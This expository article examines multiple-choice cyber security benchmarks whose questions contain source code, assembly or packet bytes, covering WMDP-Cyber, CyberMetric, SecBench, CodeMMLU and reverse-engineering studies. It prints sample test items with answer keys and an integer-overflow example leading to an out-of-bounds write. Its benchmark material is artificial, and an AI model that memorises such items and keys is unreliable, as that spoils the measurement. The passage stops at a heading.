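# Code, assembly and packet-reading questions in multiple-choice cyber security benchmarks

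## What these questions are and how common they are

Multiple-choice tests are an easy way to measure what a language model knows about cyber security. The model picks one of a handful of options for each question, and a script counts the correct answers. Most questions are a sentence or two of prose, but some include a function in a programming language, a run of processor instructions or the raw bytes of a network message. For these, the model has to work out what the material does, what it outputs or which flaw it contains.

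A source-code question can be as small as this one, in the language C:

```
int f(int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (i % 2) s += i;
    return s;
}
```

What does `f(6)` return? (A) 6 (B) 9 (C) 12 (D) 15

The function adds up the odd numbers below 6, so the answer is B.

Assembly is a readable notation for a processor's machine instructions. A question about it might show the following function, which receives a positive whole number n in `%edi` and leaves its result in `%eax`:

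```
     movl  $1, %eax
.L3: cmpl  $1, %edi
     jle   .L4
     imull %edi, %eax
     decl  %edi
     jmp   .L3
.L4: ret
```

What does the function compute? (A) the sum of the numbers from 1 to n (B) 2 to the power n (C) n factorial (D) the nth Fibonacci number

The answer is C. *With ChatGPT, do we have to rewrite our learning objectives* (2023), a case study on cyber security teaching, includes a slightly longer version of the same function, labelled `fact(int)`. Anyone turning that version into a test question would have to delete the label first.

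A packet question can consist of a single line of bytes, here the header of a message in IPv4, the addressing scheme behind much internet traffic:

```
45 00 00 3c 1c 46 40 00 40 06 b1 e6 ac 10 0a 63 ac 10 0a 0c
```

Which protocol does the packet carry? (A) TCP (B) UDP (C) ICMP (D) IGMP

The tenth byte of an IPv4 header holds a protocol number, and 06 stands for TCP, so the answer is A. Longer questions of this type use a packet capture, a recording of network traffic that test writers print either as raw bytes or as decoded fields.

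Each of these examples is an *item*, which is one test question with its answer options and key. The *key* is the option that earns the point, and the other options are *distractors*. The *artifact* is the code, disassembly, bytes or log that the item shows and asks about. Distractors need some care to write. In the C item, each one matches a particular mistake. The sum of all the numbers below 6 is 15, the sum of the even ones is 6, and a solver who adds the even numbers but runs the loop one step too far gets 12.

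### From source code to machine code and back

Before a processor can run a C program, a program called a compiler must translate the source code into machine code, a series of numbers that one family of processors can execute directly. *Cybersecurity* (2022), an overview of the field, gives three instructions from real malware. The bytes `83c001` mean `ADD EAX, 0x1`, which adds one to EAX, a register, or small storage slot inside the processor. The bytes `83f800` mean `CMP EAX, 0x0`, a comparison with zero, and `7511` means `JNZ 0x401236`, a jump to that address if the two values differed. A program called a disassembler translates machine code into assembly like this, and its output is called disassembly. It mostly looks up what the bytes mean, but it also has to do some bookkeeping. For instance, the bytes `7511` hold only the distance of the jump (hexadecimal 11, or 17 bytes), so the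 disassembler works out the address. The malware excerpt and the factorial function are both code for x86 processors, but the excerpt's notation puts the destination of an instruction first and the function's puts it last.

Compilation discards what the processor doesn't need, including comments and most variable names, and often rearranges loops. A disassembler recovers the program's instructions. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs a plausible C-like version of the code, usually without the original names. ChatGPT did something similar with the factorial function in *With ChatGPT, do we have to rewrite our learning objectives*, returning a tidy C function with variables called `result` and `x`. Neither name occurs in the assembly. `result` is a good guess at what `%eax` is for, but the programmer may have called it something else, and may have written a different kind of loop or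 no loop at all.

### Knowing, recognising, tracing

What a solver has to do differs across the three example items and depends little on whether the item shows C, assembly or bytes.

To answer the packet item, a test-taker only needs to know where the protocol number sits in the header and what 6 stands for. Someone who doesn't know these facts can't work them out from the bytes. Items on the meaning of a single instruction also test recall of facts.

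Recognising a pattern is enough to answer the assembly item. The code multiplies a running product by a counter that falls to one, which is the standard way to compute a factorial. A programmer who has seen this before will identify it without tracing each instruction.

The C item requires *tracing*, which means working out a program's state step by step to find its result. The solver follows the loop through its six passes and keeps track of `s`, which becomes 1, then 4, then 9.

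*Recall* is answering from remembered facts or familiar patterns, without working through the artifact. The border between recall and tracing is not sharp, because a solver can often use a pattern instead of a trace. Suppose the assembly item had asked for the value in `%eax` when n is 4. A trace gives 1, 4, 12 and finally 24, but a solver who recognizes the factorial can write down 24 from memory. The two methods give different answers only if the code is changed. If the first instruction loads 2 instead of 1, the trace ends at 48, while the solver who relies on the pattern still answers 24. An item that a test writer intended as a tracing exercise may therefore be answerable by recall.

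A reader can also know every instruction and still miss what the code is for. *REx86* (2025), on a language model for explaining x86 assembly, contains a snippet that swaps the upper and lower halves of a register, then neighbouring bytes, then smaller groups of bits. One can recognise the routine from its constants or by tracing a sample value through it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the general-purpose coding model used for comparison, did neither. It identified the instructions but concluded only that the program would "manipulate its bits and perform a specific transformation", which describes a lot of other code too. This single answer from a small model illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

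*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) uses a different scheme for its benchmark of 11,050 questions. It sorts them into factual knowledge, which people memorise, conceptual knowledge, which requires a grasp of the underlying principles, and procedural knowledge, which comes from hands-on practice. This scheme classifies knowledge by how people acquire it, so tracing has no obvious place in it. Even a solver who understands loops perfectly and has years of practice with them must still step through this particular loop to learn that it ends at 9.

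### WMDP-Cyber

Among public question sets, WMDP-Cyber has an unusually large share of items with artifacts. It is the cyber security part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a collection of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security that Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The collection is meant to measure hazardous knowledge in language models and to test *unlearning*, a family of methods that try to remove such knowledge from a model after training.

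Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The collection cost more than $200,000. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In their own tests, Li and colleagues used top-logit scoring, in which the model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability of coming next.

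The questions test proxies for dangerous knowledge, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers. They cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or a component of it. According to Li and colleagues, a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that does well is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

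The benchmark divides an attack into four stages: reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about a target; weaponisation and vulnerability discovery, in which the attacker finds a flaw and builds something to exploit it; exploitation; and post-exploitation, in which the attacker tries to keep control without anyone noticing. The questions on exploitation and post-exploitation are about common attack software such as Metasploit and Mimikatz. Code and packet questions belong to the weaponisation stage, where the stated aim was to measure a model's ability to "reason about both assembly and source code" and to interpret binary data such as network packets and files. The benchmark concentrates on this stage because it is frequently the hardest. Finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing the exploit can take years, whereas using a packaged exploit takes much less skill.

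Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of *knowledge* but describe these items as a measure of the ability to *reason*. The items may measure both. However, intending to test reasoning does not show that a model has to reason to answer them, just as the factorial item is not a tracing exercise merely because its writer intended it to be.

How many such items are there? In the conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues put the whole collection at 3,668 questions. The biology part has 1,273 and the chemistry part 408, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment that used both. That leaves 1,987 for WMDP-Cyber. The breakdown by category in Li and colleagues has 300 items under Function Review, which covers source code, and 298 under Packet Dissection. Assembly Review makes up the 283 that remain after one subtracts all the other categories,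 1,704 items in total, from 1,987. Together the three categories come to 881 items, or 44% of WMDP-Cyber. (The first release of the full collection was larger, at 4,157 questions, and the authors have since removed long items from the cyber part.)

The 44% comes from counting category labels, and items in other categories could also contain a few lines of code. But many of those items are plain prose. For example, Li and colleagues slightly reworded one WMDP-Cyber question to test whether unlearning held up under attack. The question was about overwriting part of an object's memory in the Safari browser and contained no code.

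### Other question sets are mostly prose

Four other sets are often used to evaluate language models on cyber security: SecEval, CyberMetric, SecBench and the computer security portion of MMLU, a general test of academic and professional knowledge. None comes with a count of the items that contain an artifact. Published work by their creators and users suggests that the share is small, but doesn't give enough information to put a number on it.

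Published descriptions of these benchmarks suggest that such questions are uncommon. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SecEval, SecBench and the MMLU portion all as tests of broad security domain knowledge. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) treats CyberMetric as a measure of declarative knowledge, meaning facts that a person can state. It says SecEval, which has over 2,000 questions, tests both recall and the application of security controls to concrete scenarios. Scenarios are still prose, though, and SecEval's topics leave out reverse engineering and malware analysis, where disassembly would be most likely to appear.

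The evidence is better for CyberMetric, because Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) explain how they made it. They fed standards, books and research papers to GPT-3.5 in chunks of about 8,000 tokens and had it write ten questions per chunk. They left out pictures when they extracted the text, and later used another model to remove questions that made no sense without outside material, such as those beginning "According to Figure 1". Of the resulting 10,000 questions, "Which document provides the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography?" is typical. A few require some working out. One has no artifact to read but still requires step-by-step work, because it asks for the XOR of the binary numbers 110101 and 101010 (a bit-by-bit comparison that gives 1 wherever the two differ). Tihanyi and colleagues report that models without a calculating tool may get it wrong.

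Filtering out questions with images probably explains part of the shortage of questions with artifacts. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) collected practice questions for professional certificates from Cisco and other bodies, and dropped every question that relied on a reference image. Networking exams often use such images to show a device's configuration or output, which would have counted as an artifact. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that practical configuration tasks are underrepresented in their collection. They also found that leading models had perfect or near-perfect scores on both the MMLU portion and the 80-question version of CyberMetric, so these prose questions now do little to distinguish strong models.

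A question can contain technical notation without requiring the solver to read code or packets. In a sample question from *SECURE* (2024), a benchmark with many questions on industrial systems, the solver must choose which protocol function an operator can disable to prevent unauthorised shutdowns, and the options include "DNP3 0x0D". Although the hexadecimal code looks like packet data, the solver has nothing to decode and only needs to know what the function does.

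SecBench is by far the largest of the four and the only one with labels that might help in counting the items that contain code or packets, though the labels set neither an upper nor a lower limit on that number. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SecBench*, gathered 44,823 multiple-choice items, most of them through a public question-writing contest and about 80% of them in Chinese. They had GPT-4 sort the items into "knowledge retention" and "logical reasoning". It labelled 90.8% as retention, which they consider reasonable because multiple-choice questions tend to be short. The other 9.2%, some 4,100 items, do not all contain code or packets. In the sample printed under "logical reasoning", an organisation learns that a file-transfer service on one of its servers has serious vulnerabilities and shuts the service down. The solver has to choose between risk reduction, avoidance, transfer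 and acceptance, and needs little more than the four definitions to pick the correct answer, avoidance. GPT-4 may well also have labelled some questions about a single printed command as retention.

The computer security portion of MMLU has only 100 items, few enough to count the artifacts by hand. At least one item refers to a program that is missing from the distributed data. The question is which style of fuzzer, a tool that bombards software with malformed input to find crashes, would be more likely to reach every line of code "in the following program".

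## Questions about source code: output, behaviour and type of vulnerability

The C function below joins two blocks of bytes. Its arguments are the blocks, `a` and `b`, and their lengths, `na` and `nb`.

```
uint8_t *g(const uint8_t *a, uint8_t na,
           const uint8_t *b, uint8_t nb) {
    uint8_t n = na + nb;
    uint8_t *p = malloc(n);
    printf("%d\n", n);
    memcpy(p, a, na);
    memcpy(p + na, b, nb);
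    return p;
}
```

`g` adds the lengths, reserves that many bytes of memory with `malloc`, prints the number and copies the blocks into the reserved memory, one after the other. This works unless the lengths add up to more than 255, the largest number that `n`, a `uint8_t` (an unsigned 8-bit integer), can hold. Suppose the lengths are 250 and 10. The sum is 260, but `n` keeps only the remainder after division by 256, which is 4. `malloc` therefore reserves 4 bytes, but `g` copies 260, and the last 256 overwrite whatever the program keeps past the end of the reserved memory. Attackers can sometimes use a write like this to take control of a program.

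A test writer could ask what a function prints, what it does or which flaw it has. Each question requires different knowledge, and the writer has to determine the correct answer in a different way.

### What does it print?

For lengths of 250 and 10, which number does `g` print? (A) 4 (B) 5 (C) 255 (D) 260

The key is A. The solver has to know how much a `uint8_t` holds and what C does with the excess. The tracing then takes one line, and the copying doesn't affect the answer. Forgetting the limit gives 260, assuming the value stops at its maximum gives 255, and subtracting 255 instead of 256 gives 5. The options also help a little, since anyone who knows the limit can rule out 260 without calculating.

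Running the code is normally a very reliable way for the writer to find the key, but vulnerable code needs some care because the C standard guarantees nothing about a program that writes outside its memory. The stray bytes could even overwrite text still waiting to be printed. It is safer to stop the program before the copying or to ask for the value of `n`.

In early 2023, language models did poorly on output questions even when the code was harmless and written for beginners. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI models on 530 questions from three Python courses. The best model, text-davinci-003, correctly answered 77.9% of the questions without code and 59.5% of those with code. On the 110 questions about a snippet's output, it scored only 48.2%. It did much better at filling in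 a blank (11 out of 13), which is close to the next-word prediction it was trained on.

These figures don't isolate the effect of code, because the two groups of questions were about different things. Savelka and colleagues acknowledge that the questions with code may simply have been harder. An example they tried on ChatGPT is more revealing. The program divides the number a user types by the count of characters typed, and prints "Very bad input..." if it divides by zero. When the user types 0, the program divides 0 by 1 and prints 0.0. ChatGPT chose "Very bad input...", even though it could explain the program correctly line by line. A zero near an error handler for division by zero is a familiar pattern, but it leads to the wrong answer here.

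The same group soon revised its findings in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, published in summer 2023. GPT-4 scored 81.3% on questions with code, 91.3% on those without and 78.2% on questions about output. The gap between questions with and without code had shrunk from 18 percentage points to 10. GPT-4 had been told to give only the answer, so it could not write out a trace. When the researchers let it explain its answers to some of the multi-step questions it had missed, it corrected some of its errors but not all. Models have improved greatly since then and these percentages are out of date, but anyone reading an output score still needs to know whether the model was allowed to write down its steps.

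Other questions ask how a run ends. *CodeMMLU*, by Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024), contains nearly 20,000 multiple-choice questions on programming in general, including about 6,000 of this type. Each shows a Python or Java program, and the possible outcomes include a compile error, a runtime error, running out of time or memory, and a normal finish. The key is found by running the program, and the distractors are chosen at random from the other outcomes. Some of these items may require tracing the whole program, while others can be answered at a glance by spotting a misplaced bracket. `g` would make a poor item of this type, because an out-of-bounds write crashes the program on some machines and passes unnoticed on others.

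### What does it do?

What does `g` return? (A) a new block containing `a` followed by `b` (B) the bytes that `a` and `b` have in common (C) the longer of the two blocks (D) a copy of `a` with its first bytes replaced by `b`

The intended answer is A, and most programmers would see it quickly without working out any values. The second copy begins where the first one ends, which is how C programs usually join data. If the function were named `concat`, programmers could answer without reading its body.

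A single run of the code cannot establish this key. Somebody has to judge that A describes the function well enough and that the other three options don't. That judgement is open to challenge, because with lengths of 250 and 10 the "new block" has room for only 4 of the 260 bytes. Option A describes what the programmer intended, and what the code does when the lengths are small enough. A second expert, like the one who read each question in WMDP-Cyber, might catch the problem and ask for the lengths to be stated.

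An item about a particular call is harder to answer from the general look of the code. An example is "How many bytes does `g` write past the end of the reserved memory when the lengths are 250 and 10?", with the options (A) 0, (B) 246, (C) 256 and (D) 260. A solver who assumes the code works as the programmer intended will answer 0, one who counts only the first copy will answer 246, and one who forgets that the first 4 bytes fit will answer 260. To get the correct answer, 256, the solver has to follow the value of `n` into `malloc` and add up both copies.

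In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 sometimes answered according to what the code seemed intended to do rather than what it did. Savelka and colleagues examined the 67 questions with code that GPT-4 got wrong and attributed 13 of the errors to this. In one case, a program calculated a result but the line that printed it was commented out, so the computer would skip it. GPT-4 answered as if the line were active. They attributed another 19 errors to reasoning over several steps. In 13 cases, GPT-4's explanation showed that the question was ambiguous, so the test was partly responsible for nearly a fifth of the apparent errors.

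Answer keys for behaviour questions can also be generated automatically. *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) did this for 9,401 questions about C code, using 377 files from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial programs in which each flawed function comes with a safe counterpart. A tool graphed how data moves through each program and which conditions control which statements, then used the graphs to generate questions on whether changing one element would affect a particular function call. In `g`, for instance, changing `nb` affects the first `memcpy`, although `nb` doesn't appear on that line. The change alters `n`, which alters the amount of memory at `p`, where the first copy goes. The more steps there are between the two elements, the harder the question.

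Llama 3.1 405B did best of the eleven models in the study, averaging 68.6% on these questions when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-4-turbo scored 62.9%, and most of the smaller models scored between 30% and 50%.

The benchmark also has questions about altered code, for which the researchers' tool rewrote the Juliet programs into safe, unsafe and "impaired" versions. An impaired version avoids the flaw but no longer does its job. For example, making `g` refuse any pair of lengths that add up to more than 255 would produce a safe version, while making it skip the copying would produce an impaired one. Without worked examples, every model averaged below 32% on the three types of question that used such versions. Li, Branco and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on pattern matching than on logical reasoning.

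That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The researchers limited answers to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left no room to trace the code in writing, and they left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because of its cost. Some scores were also strangely low. On the questions about choosing a repair, two models got 0% and Llama 3.1 405B got 2.7%, although the options were shuffled and a model that always picked the same letter would have done far better. Scores near zero suggest that the models consistently preferred one wrong option or answered in a form that the scoring couldn't use, and neither tells us much about how well they follow code.

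Behaviour questions can also give a description and ask for the code that fits it. *CodeMMLU* has three such types, which ask for a complete solution to a programming problem, the missing piece of a program or the right fix for a bug. Language models wrote the distractors. The researchers then ran them against tests and kept those that executed but passed fewer than half of the tests, or none. Testing is a good way to make sure that a distractor is wrong, which judgement alone can't always do.

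On these three types and the questions about how a run ends, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score in *CodeMMLU*, at 62.8%, and GPT-4o scored 53.9%. GPT-4o mini scored 20.3%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. *CodeMMLU* used a simple text search to find the chosen letter and counted any response without a match as unanswered, which may partly explain the low score. The position of the correct answer also mattered a great deal, at least for older models. A 34-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama chose the correct solution less than 1% of the time when it was listed first, but 77% of the time when the same solutions were listed second.

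### Which flaw does it have?

Test writers usually name flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type of software flaw a number. An item about `g` might look like this:

Which vulnerability does `g` contain? (A) integer overflow (CWE-190) (B) out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) (C) SQL injection (CWE-89) (D) use after free (CWE-416)

Both A and B are correct, because the sum overflows and this causes the out-of-bounds copy. The item needs wording that singles out one of them. "Which flaw is the root cause?" makes A the key, and "What goes wrong when the second `memcpy` runs?" makes B the key. The catalogue also has an entry for the combination, CWE-680, which a writer could offer as a single option in place of A and B.

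Other distractors could also be defensible answers to this item. C does the addition in a wider type and loses the excess only when it stores the result in `n`, so a pedantic solver could defend "numeric truncation" (CWE-197). `g` also never checks whether `malloc` succeeded. If it failed, `p` would be a null pointer, which points to no usable memory, and the copying would try to write there. A writer thinking only about the overflow could easily add "null pointer dereference" (CWE-476) as a distractor and so create another correct answer.

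To answer a flaw question, the solver must know what the categories mean. In principle, the solver must also trace a dangerous value from its source to where it does damage, but can often eliminate the wrong options instead. When the alternatives are SQL injection and use after free, the solver only needs to notice that `g` contains no database query and never frees any memory.

The answer key often comes from labels in an existing dataset, and those labels vary in quality. *VulDetectBench* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a label accuracy of 80% for Devign and 54% for Big-Vul, two widely used collections of real code. Both take their labels from records of changes that programmers made to fix flaws. *VulDetectBench* therefore uses these collections only for examples of code without a vulnerability, and takes its flawed code from more carefully annotated sources, including the Juliet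 suite.

The item on vulnerability type has five options: the correct CWE type, a broader category that contains it, two unrelated types and "No Vulnerability". The lenient scoring rule gives a full point for either the exact type or the broader category, while the strict rule gives half a point for the broader category. This is a sensible way to treat an answer that is correct but vague.

It wouldn't fix the item about `g`, though, because integer overflow is neither a broader nor a narrower version of an out-of-bounds write. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) places integer overflow under CWE-682, for incorrect calculations, and out-of-bounds reads under CWE-664, for mishandled resources. Out-of-bounds writes also belong under CWE-664. If the key were CWE-787, a solver who correctly found the overflow would get no credit under either rule. One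 alternative is to allow several labels at once. *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) has a test of this kind, with CWE-190 and CWE-787 among its ten labels, but an item with a single key can't accept more than one.

The opposite mistake is to give credit for finding the wrong flaw. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a real function that calls a helper to allocate memory and then uses the result without checking it. If the requested amount is zero, the helper returns a null pointer and the function fails. The same function also uses another, unrelated pointer that could be null. Programmers fixed the first problem, so that is the one a model is supposed to find in a benchmark. But a model that reports the second has also named a null pointer dereference, and a grader who compares only the categories will mark it correct. A multiple-choice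 item whose correct answer is "null pointer dereference" has the same weakness.

In *ChainVul*, a model or agent writes a report on each of 1,000 real vulnerabilities instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Each report is graded on whether it identifies the statements and conditions that make up the root cause. According to Sun and colleagues, this made the grading about 30% more accurate.

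The example also shows why a snippet can be too short for its question. Without the helper's code, a solver can't tell that a request for zero bytes returns a null pointer. In *ChainVul*, the conventional annotations, which mark the code that a fix changed, were not enough to describe nearly 60% of the samples. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* argues that earlier tests underestimated models because they left out context. Whether `g` is vulnerable also depends on code that the item doesn't show, because the overflow couldn't happen if every caller kept the sum of the lengths to 255 or less.

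Picking the right category is also easier than finding the flaw. *VulDetectBench* tested 17 models, and the better ones scored above 80% at deciding whether code was vulnerable and naming the type of flaw. Accuracy was below 30% on more detailed tasks, including finding the line that causes the flaw and the line that triggers it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the detailed tasks offered no answer options and used only code from real projects, while the easier ones also included short and artificial programs. Still, a solver would have to find both the line in `g` that causes the flaw and the line that triggers it to tell the two correct answers apart.

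### What the question gives away

The question "Which vulnerability does this code have?" implies that the code has one. Someone reviewing a real program doesn't know in advance whether a function is vulnerable, and most of the functions they read won't be.

In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without the hint on the 100 vulnerable Python snippets of SALLM, a dataset that covers 45 CWE types. With the hint, they told the model that the code contained at least one vulnerability and asked it to name the vulnerability and its CWE number. Without it, they asked whether there were any vulnerabilities and, if so, for the CWE number. The models answered in their own words, and people marked each answer from 1 to 5. An answer that correctly identified a flaw earned 3 if the CWE number was wrong or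 missing and 4 if it was right. A 5 required a comprehensive answer, which might also cover secondary weaknesses.

| Model | Average with the hint | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.90 | 4.08 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.33 / 4.30 | 4.21 / 4.13 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 4.17 / 4.23 | 4.10 / 4.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.05 / 3.87 | 3.80 / 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.87 / 3.68 | 3.85 / 3.80 |

Where there are two figures, the first comes from a run with little randomness in the model's answers and the second from a run with more. GPT-5-Mini allowed only one setting.

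GPT-5-Mini lost 0.82 points without the hint. No other model lost more than 0.25, and Llama and Qwen each did slightly better without it in one of their two runs. Differences that small mean little because the markers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement) and each model answered each question once per setting.

The hint may have made GPT-5-Mini's answers fuller without helping it to find the main flaw. Under the marking scheme, a model would average 4.08 by naming the correct flaw and number nearly every time and adding nothing more. The version with the hint asked "What vulnerability(ies) do you identify in this code?", which invites a longer list, and a longer list could turn a 4 into a 5. The averages alone can't show whether this explains the difference or whether the model overlooks many flaws unless someone warns it.

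Siddiq and colleagues also asked the models how an attacker could exploit each flaw, this time adding a version of the question that named the exact flaw. GPT-5-Mini averaged 4.05 with no hint and 4.65 with a hint only that a flaw existed. Naming the flaw brought no further gain, with an average of 4.49.

All 100 snippets were vulnerable, which limits what the comparison can show, because a model that answered "yes" to every question about whether a flaw existed would always have been right. In one part of *SV-TrustEval-C*, models had to label plain Juliet functions as vulnerable or not, with "do not know" as a third option. Both versions of CodeLlama and the CodeQwen model called every function vulnerable, so they got 100% of the unsafe functions right and 0% of the safe ones. Llama 3.1 405B scored 87% on the unsafe functions and 24% on the safe ones. The researchers had already replaced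 revealing names such as "good" and "bad" with neutral words. Names can affect how well models detect flaws. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 models and found that disguising the names in the code made most of them worse at it.

If every item on a test asks which vulnerability the code contains, a model that treats all code as vulnerable loses no marks for doing so. An option such as "No Vulnerability" helps only if it is sometimes the correct answer. Liu and colleagues include it in *VulDetectBench* but describe it as one of the incorrect choices, and their question still asks for "the vulnerability type of the code". If the option is never correct, a model that has seen a few of these items can learn to ignore it. To test whether a model can recognise sound code, a writer has to include some, for instance a version of `g` in which `n` is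 a `size_t`, an integer type large enough to hold 260.

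## Questions about assembly and decompiled code

The five x86 instructions below form a loop. In this notation the destination comes first, so `add eax, ecx` adds the value in the register `ecx` to the value in `eax`.

```
      mov  eax, 0
      mov  ecx, 5
next: add  eax, ecx
      dec  ecx
      jnz  next
```

What does `eax` hold when the loop ends? (A) 10 (B) 14 (C) 15 (D) 120

The first two instructions set `eax` to 0 and `ecx` to 5. Each pass through the loop adds `ecx` to `eax` and lowers `ecx` by 1. Then `jnz` ("jump if not zero") goes back to the label `next` unless `ecx` has reached 0.

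| Pass | `eax` after `add` | `ecx` after `dec` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |

The answer is C. Stopping one pass early gives 14, and lowering `ecx` before adding it gives 10. Solvers who mistake the loop for the factorial function, which also counts down to one, get the last option, 120 (5 factorial).

A solver can also get 15 without tracing the code. An experienced programmer will see a running total and a counter that falls from 5 to 1, recognise the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and apply the formula n(n + 1)/2.

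Swapping the `add` and `dec` lines separates the two methods. The correct answer becomes 0, but a solver who relies on the pattern still answers 15, and one who notices the swap but assumes that the loop stops when `ecx` reaches zero answers 10. The `jnz` instruction checks the zero flag, a single bit that records whether the latest arithmetic result was zero. After the swap, that result is the total in `eax`, not the value of `ecx`, so the loop continues past `ecx` = 0 and starts adding negative numbers. The total goes 4, 7, 9, 10, 10, 9, 7, 4 and then 0, which ends the loop. C has no flags, so a solver who reads only C never has to keep track of one.

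### What compilation removes

In C, the original loop could be `for (int i = 5; i > 0; i--) total += i;`. The assembly has no `total`, `int` or `for`, so the reader has to work out that `eax` holds a total and that a backward jump makes a loop. An optimising compiler would probably calculate the total at compile time and replace the whole loop with `mov eax, 15`. Nobody could recover the loop from that instruction, because many other programs compile to it too.

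*REFORGE* (2026), which describes a way to test whether models can name decompiled functions, calls compilation "a lossy, many-to-one transformation". Optimisation can also copy a function into the code that calls it, merge it with another or delete it, so a source function may have no counterpart in the compiled program.

Software companies often strip a program before they release it, which deletes its debugging information and its table of function names. *CP-BCS* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of about twenty instructions. The programmer named the function `gss_del_sec_context` and described it as freeing all the resources associated with a context. In the stripped version, the functions it calls have placeholder names such as `sub_FFFFFFFF8175287F`. A reader can see that the code checks whether a pointer is zero, makes three calls and then overwrites the pointer with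 zero. This looks like cleanup, but the reader can't tell from the code what it cleans up. If an item's correct answer were "frees a security context", a solver could reach it only by eliminating the other options.

Ye and colleagues point out that the names of external functions often remain after a program is stripped, and that these names can reveal a lot about what the code does. For example, stripped code that calls `opendir`, `readdir` and `remove` probably deletes the files in a folder.

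A decompiler restores some of the structure, but its output can mislead. *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows two programs before and after decompilation with Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency. The first, `delete_listen`, waits for a message from the network. If the message begins with d, the program deletes every file in the folder whose path follows, and if it begins with q, the program quits.

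In the source code, an array called `buffer` holds the whole message, and the path starts at `buffer[1]`. Ghidra split the array into a single character, `local_418`, and a separate array, `auStack1047`. A reader has to reconstruct the layout of the stack, the memory where a function keeps its local variables, to see that the two belong together. The numbers in the names are distances from a fixed point on the stack. The 418 in the first name is hexadecimal for 1,048, one more than the 1047 in the second, so the two variables are next to each other.

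The second program, `pid_d`, is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard algorithm for keeping a quantity such as temperature at a target. It contains the call `pid_init(&state, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2)`. In Ghidra's version, 0.7 appears as `0x3f333333`, which is how the processor stores that number, and the pointer to `state` comes last instead of first. The pointer moves because of the calling convention, the rules for which registers carry a function's arguments and result. On this type of processor, pointers and fractional numbers go in different registers, so the machine code doesn't record whether the programmer listed the pointer first or last.

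### The Pop Quiz study

Pearce and colleagues tested whether code-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model for writing code, could read code like this without special training. They wrote 14 short C programs so that the model could not have seen them before. Eight performed security-related tasks, such as deleting files, downloading a file or encrypting text. The other six were algorithms of the kind used in industrial control systems, including PID controllers and digital filters. The researchers also included five samples of real malware from a public archive.

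The model was given the same program in several forms: as written, with random names and values, and compiled and then decompiled. The decompiled code came in three versions, one made with full debugging information, one with function names only and one with neither.

The researchers began with open questions, which they marked by hand. When shown the original code of `delete_listen`, the model correctly described the message as the letter d followed by a path. When shown the decompiled version, it described "a string of length 0x400", which is the size of the buffer. The split array may have caused this error. When the researchers asked which two commands the server responds to, the model named d and q and was nearly right about what each does, so some of the failure came from the wording of the question.

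When Pearce and colleagues asked the model for the purpose of the stripped version of `pid_d`, it answered that the code printed the values of a cubic polynomial. But when they asked whether it was true or false that the code implemented a PID controller, the model answered "True". It also correctly rejected the statement that the code did *not* implement one. They took this as a success and built a large automatic quiz from such pairs of opposing statements.

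Over the whole study, the model answered 72,754 of 136,260 questions correctly, or 53%. Guessing gives 50% on true/false questions, but the total also includes open questions, where guessing gets almost nothing. It combines four experiments:

| Experiment | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| True/false questions on `pid_d`, to choose the model's settings | 51,840 | 55.2% |
| Main true/false quiz | 50,400 | 49.7% |
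| True/false quiz on real malware | 4,320 | 47.1% |
| True/false and open questions on two programs, with more and more names randomised | 29,700 | 57.4% |

The main quiz is the best measure of the four, and its score is no better than guessing. The malware score depends partly on the quality of the answer key, which came from capa, a tool that uses rules to identify what a compiled program can do.

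The average hides large differences between the forms of the code. Pearce and colleagues print the number of correct answers for each program and question. For four of the control programs (a PID controller called `pid_s`, the filters `fir` and `iir`, and `dot_product`, which multiplies two lists of numbers element by element and adds up the results), the counts come to:

| Form of the code | Correct out of 1,440 | Share |
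|---|---|---|
| As written | 873 | 61% |
| Names and values randomised | 812 | 56% |
| Decompiled, with debugging information | 782 | 54% |
| Decompiled, with function names only | 668 | 46% |
| Decompiled and stripped | 608 | 42% |

The model did worse with each loss of information. It is less obvious why its score fell below 50%, since random guessing would give a score close to that.

### What the paired questions reveal

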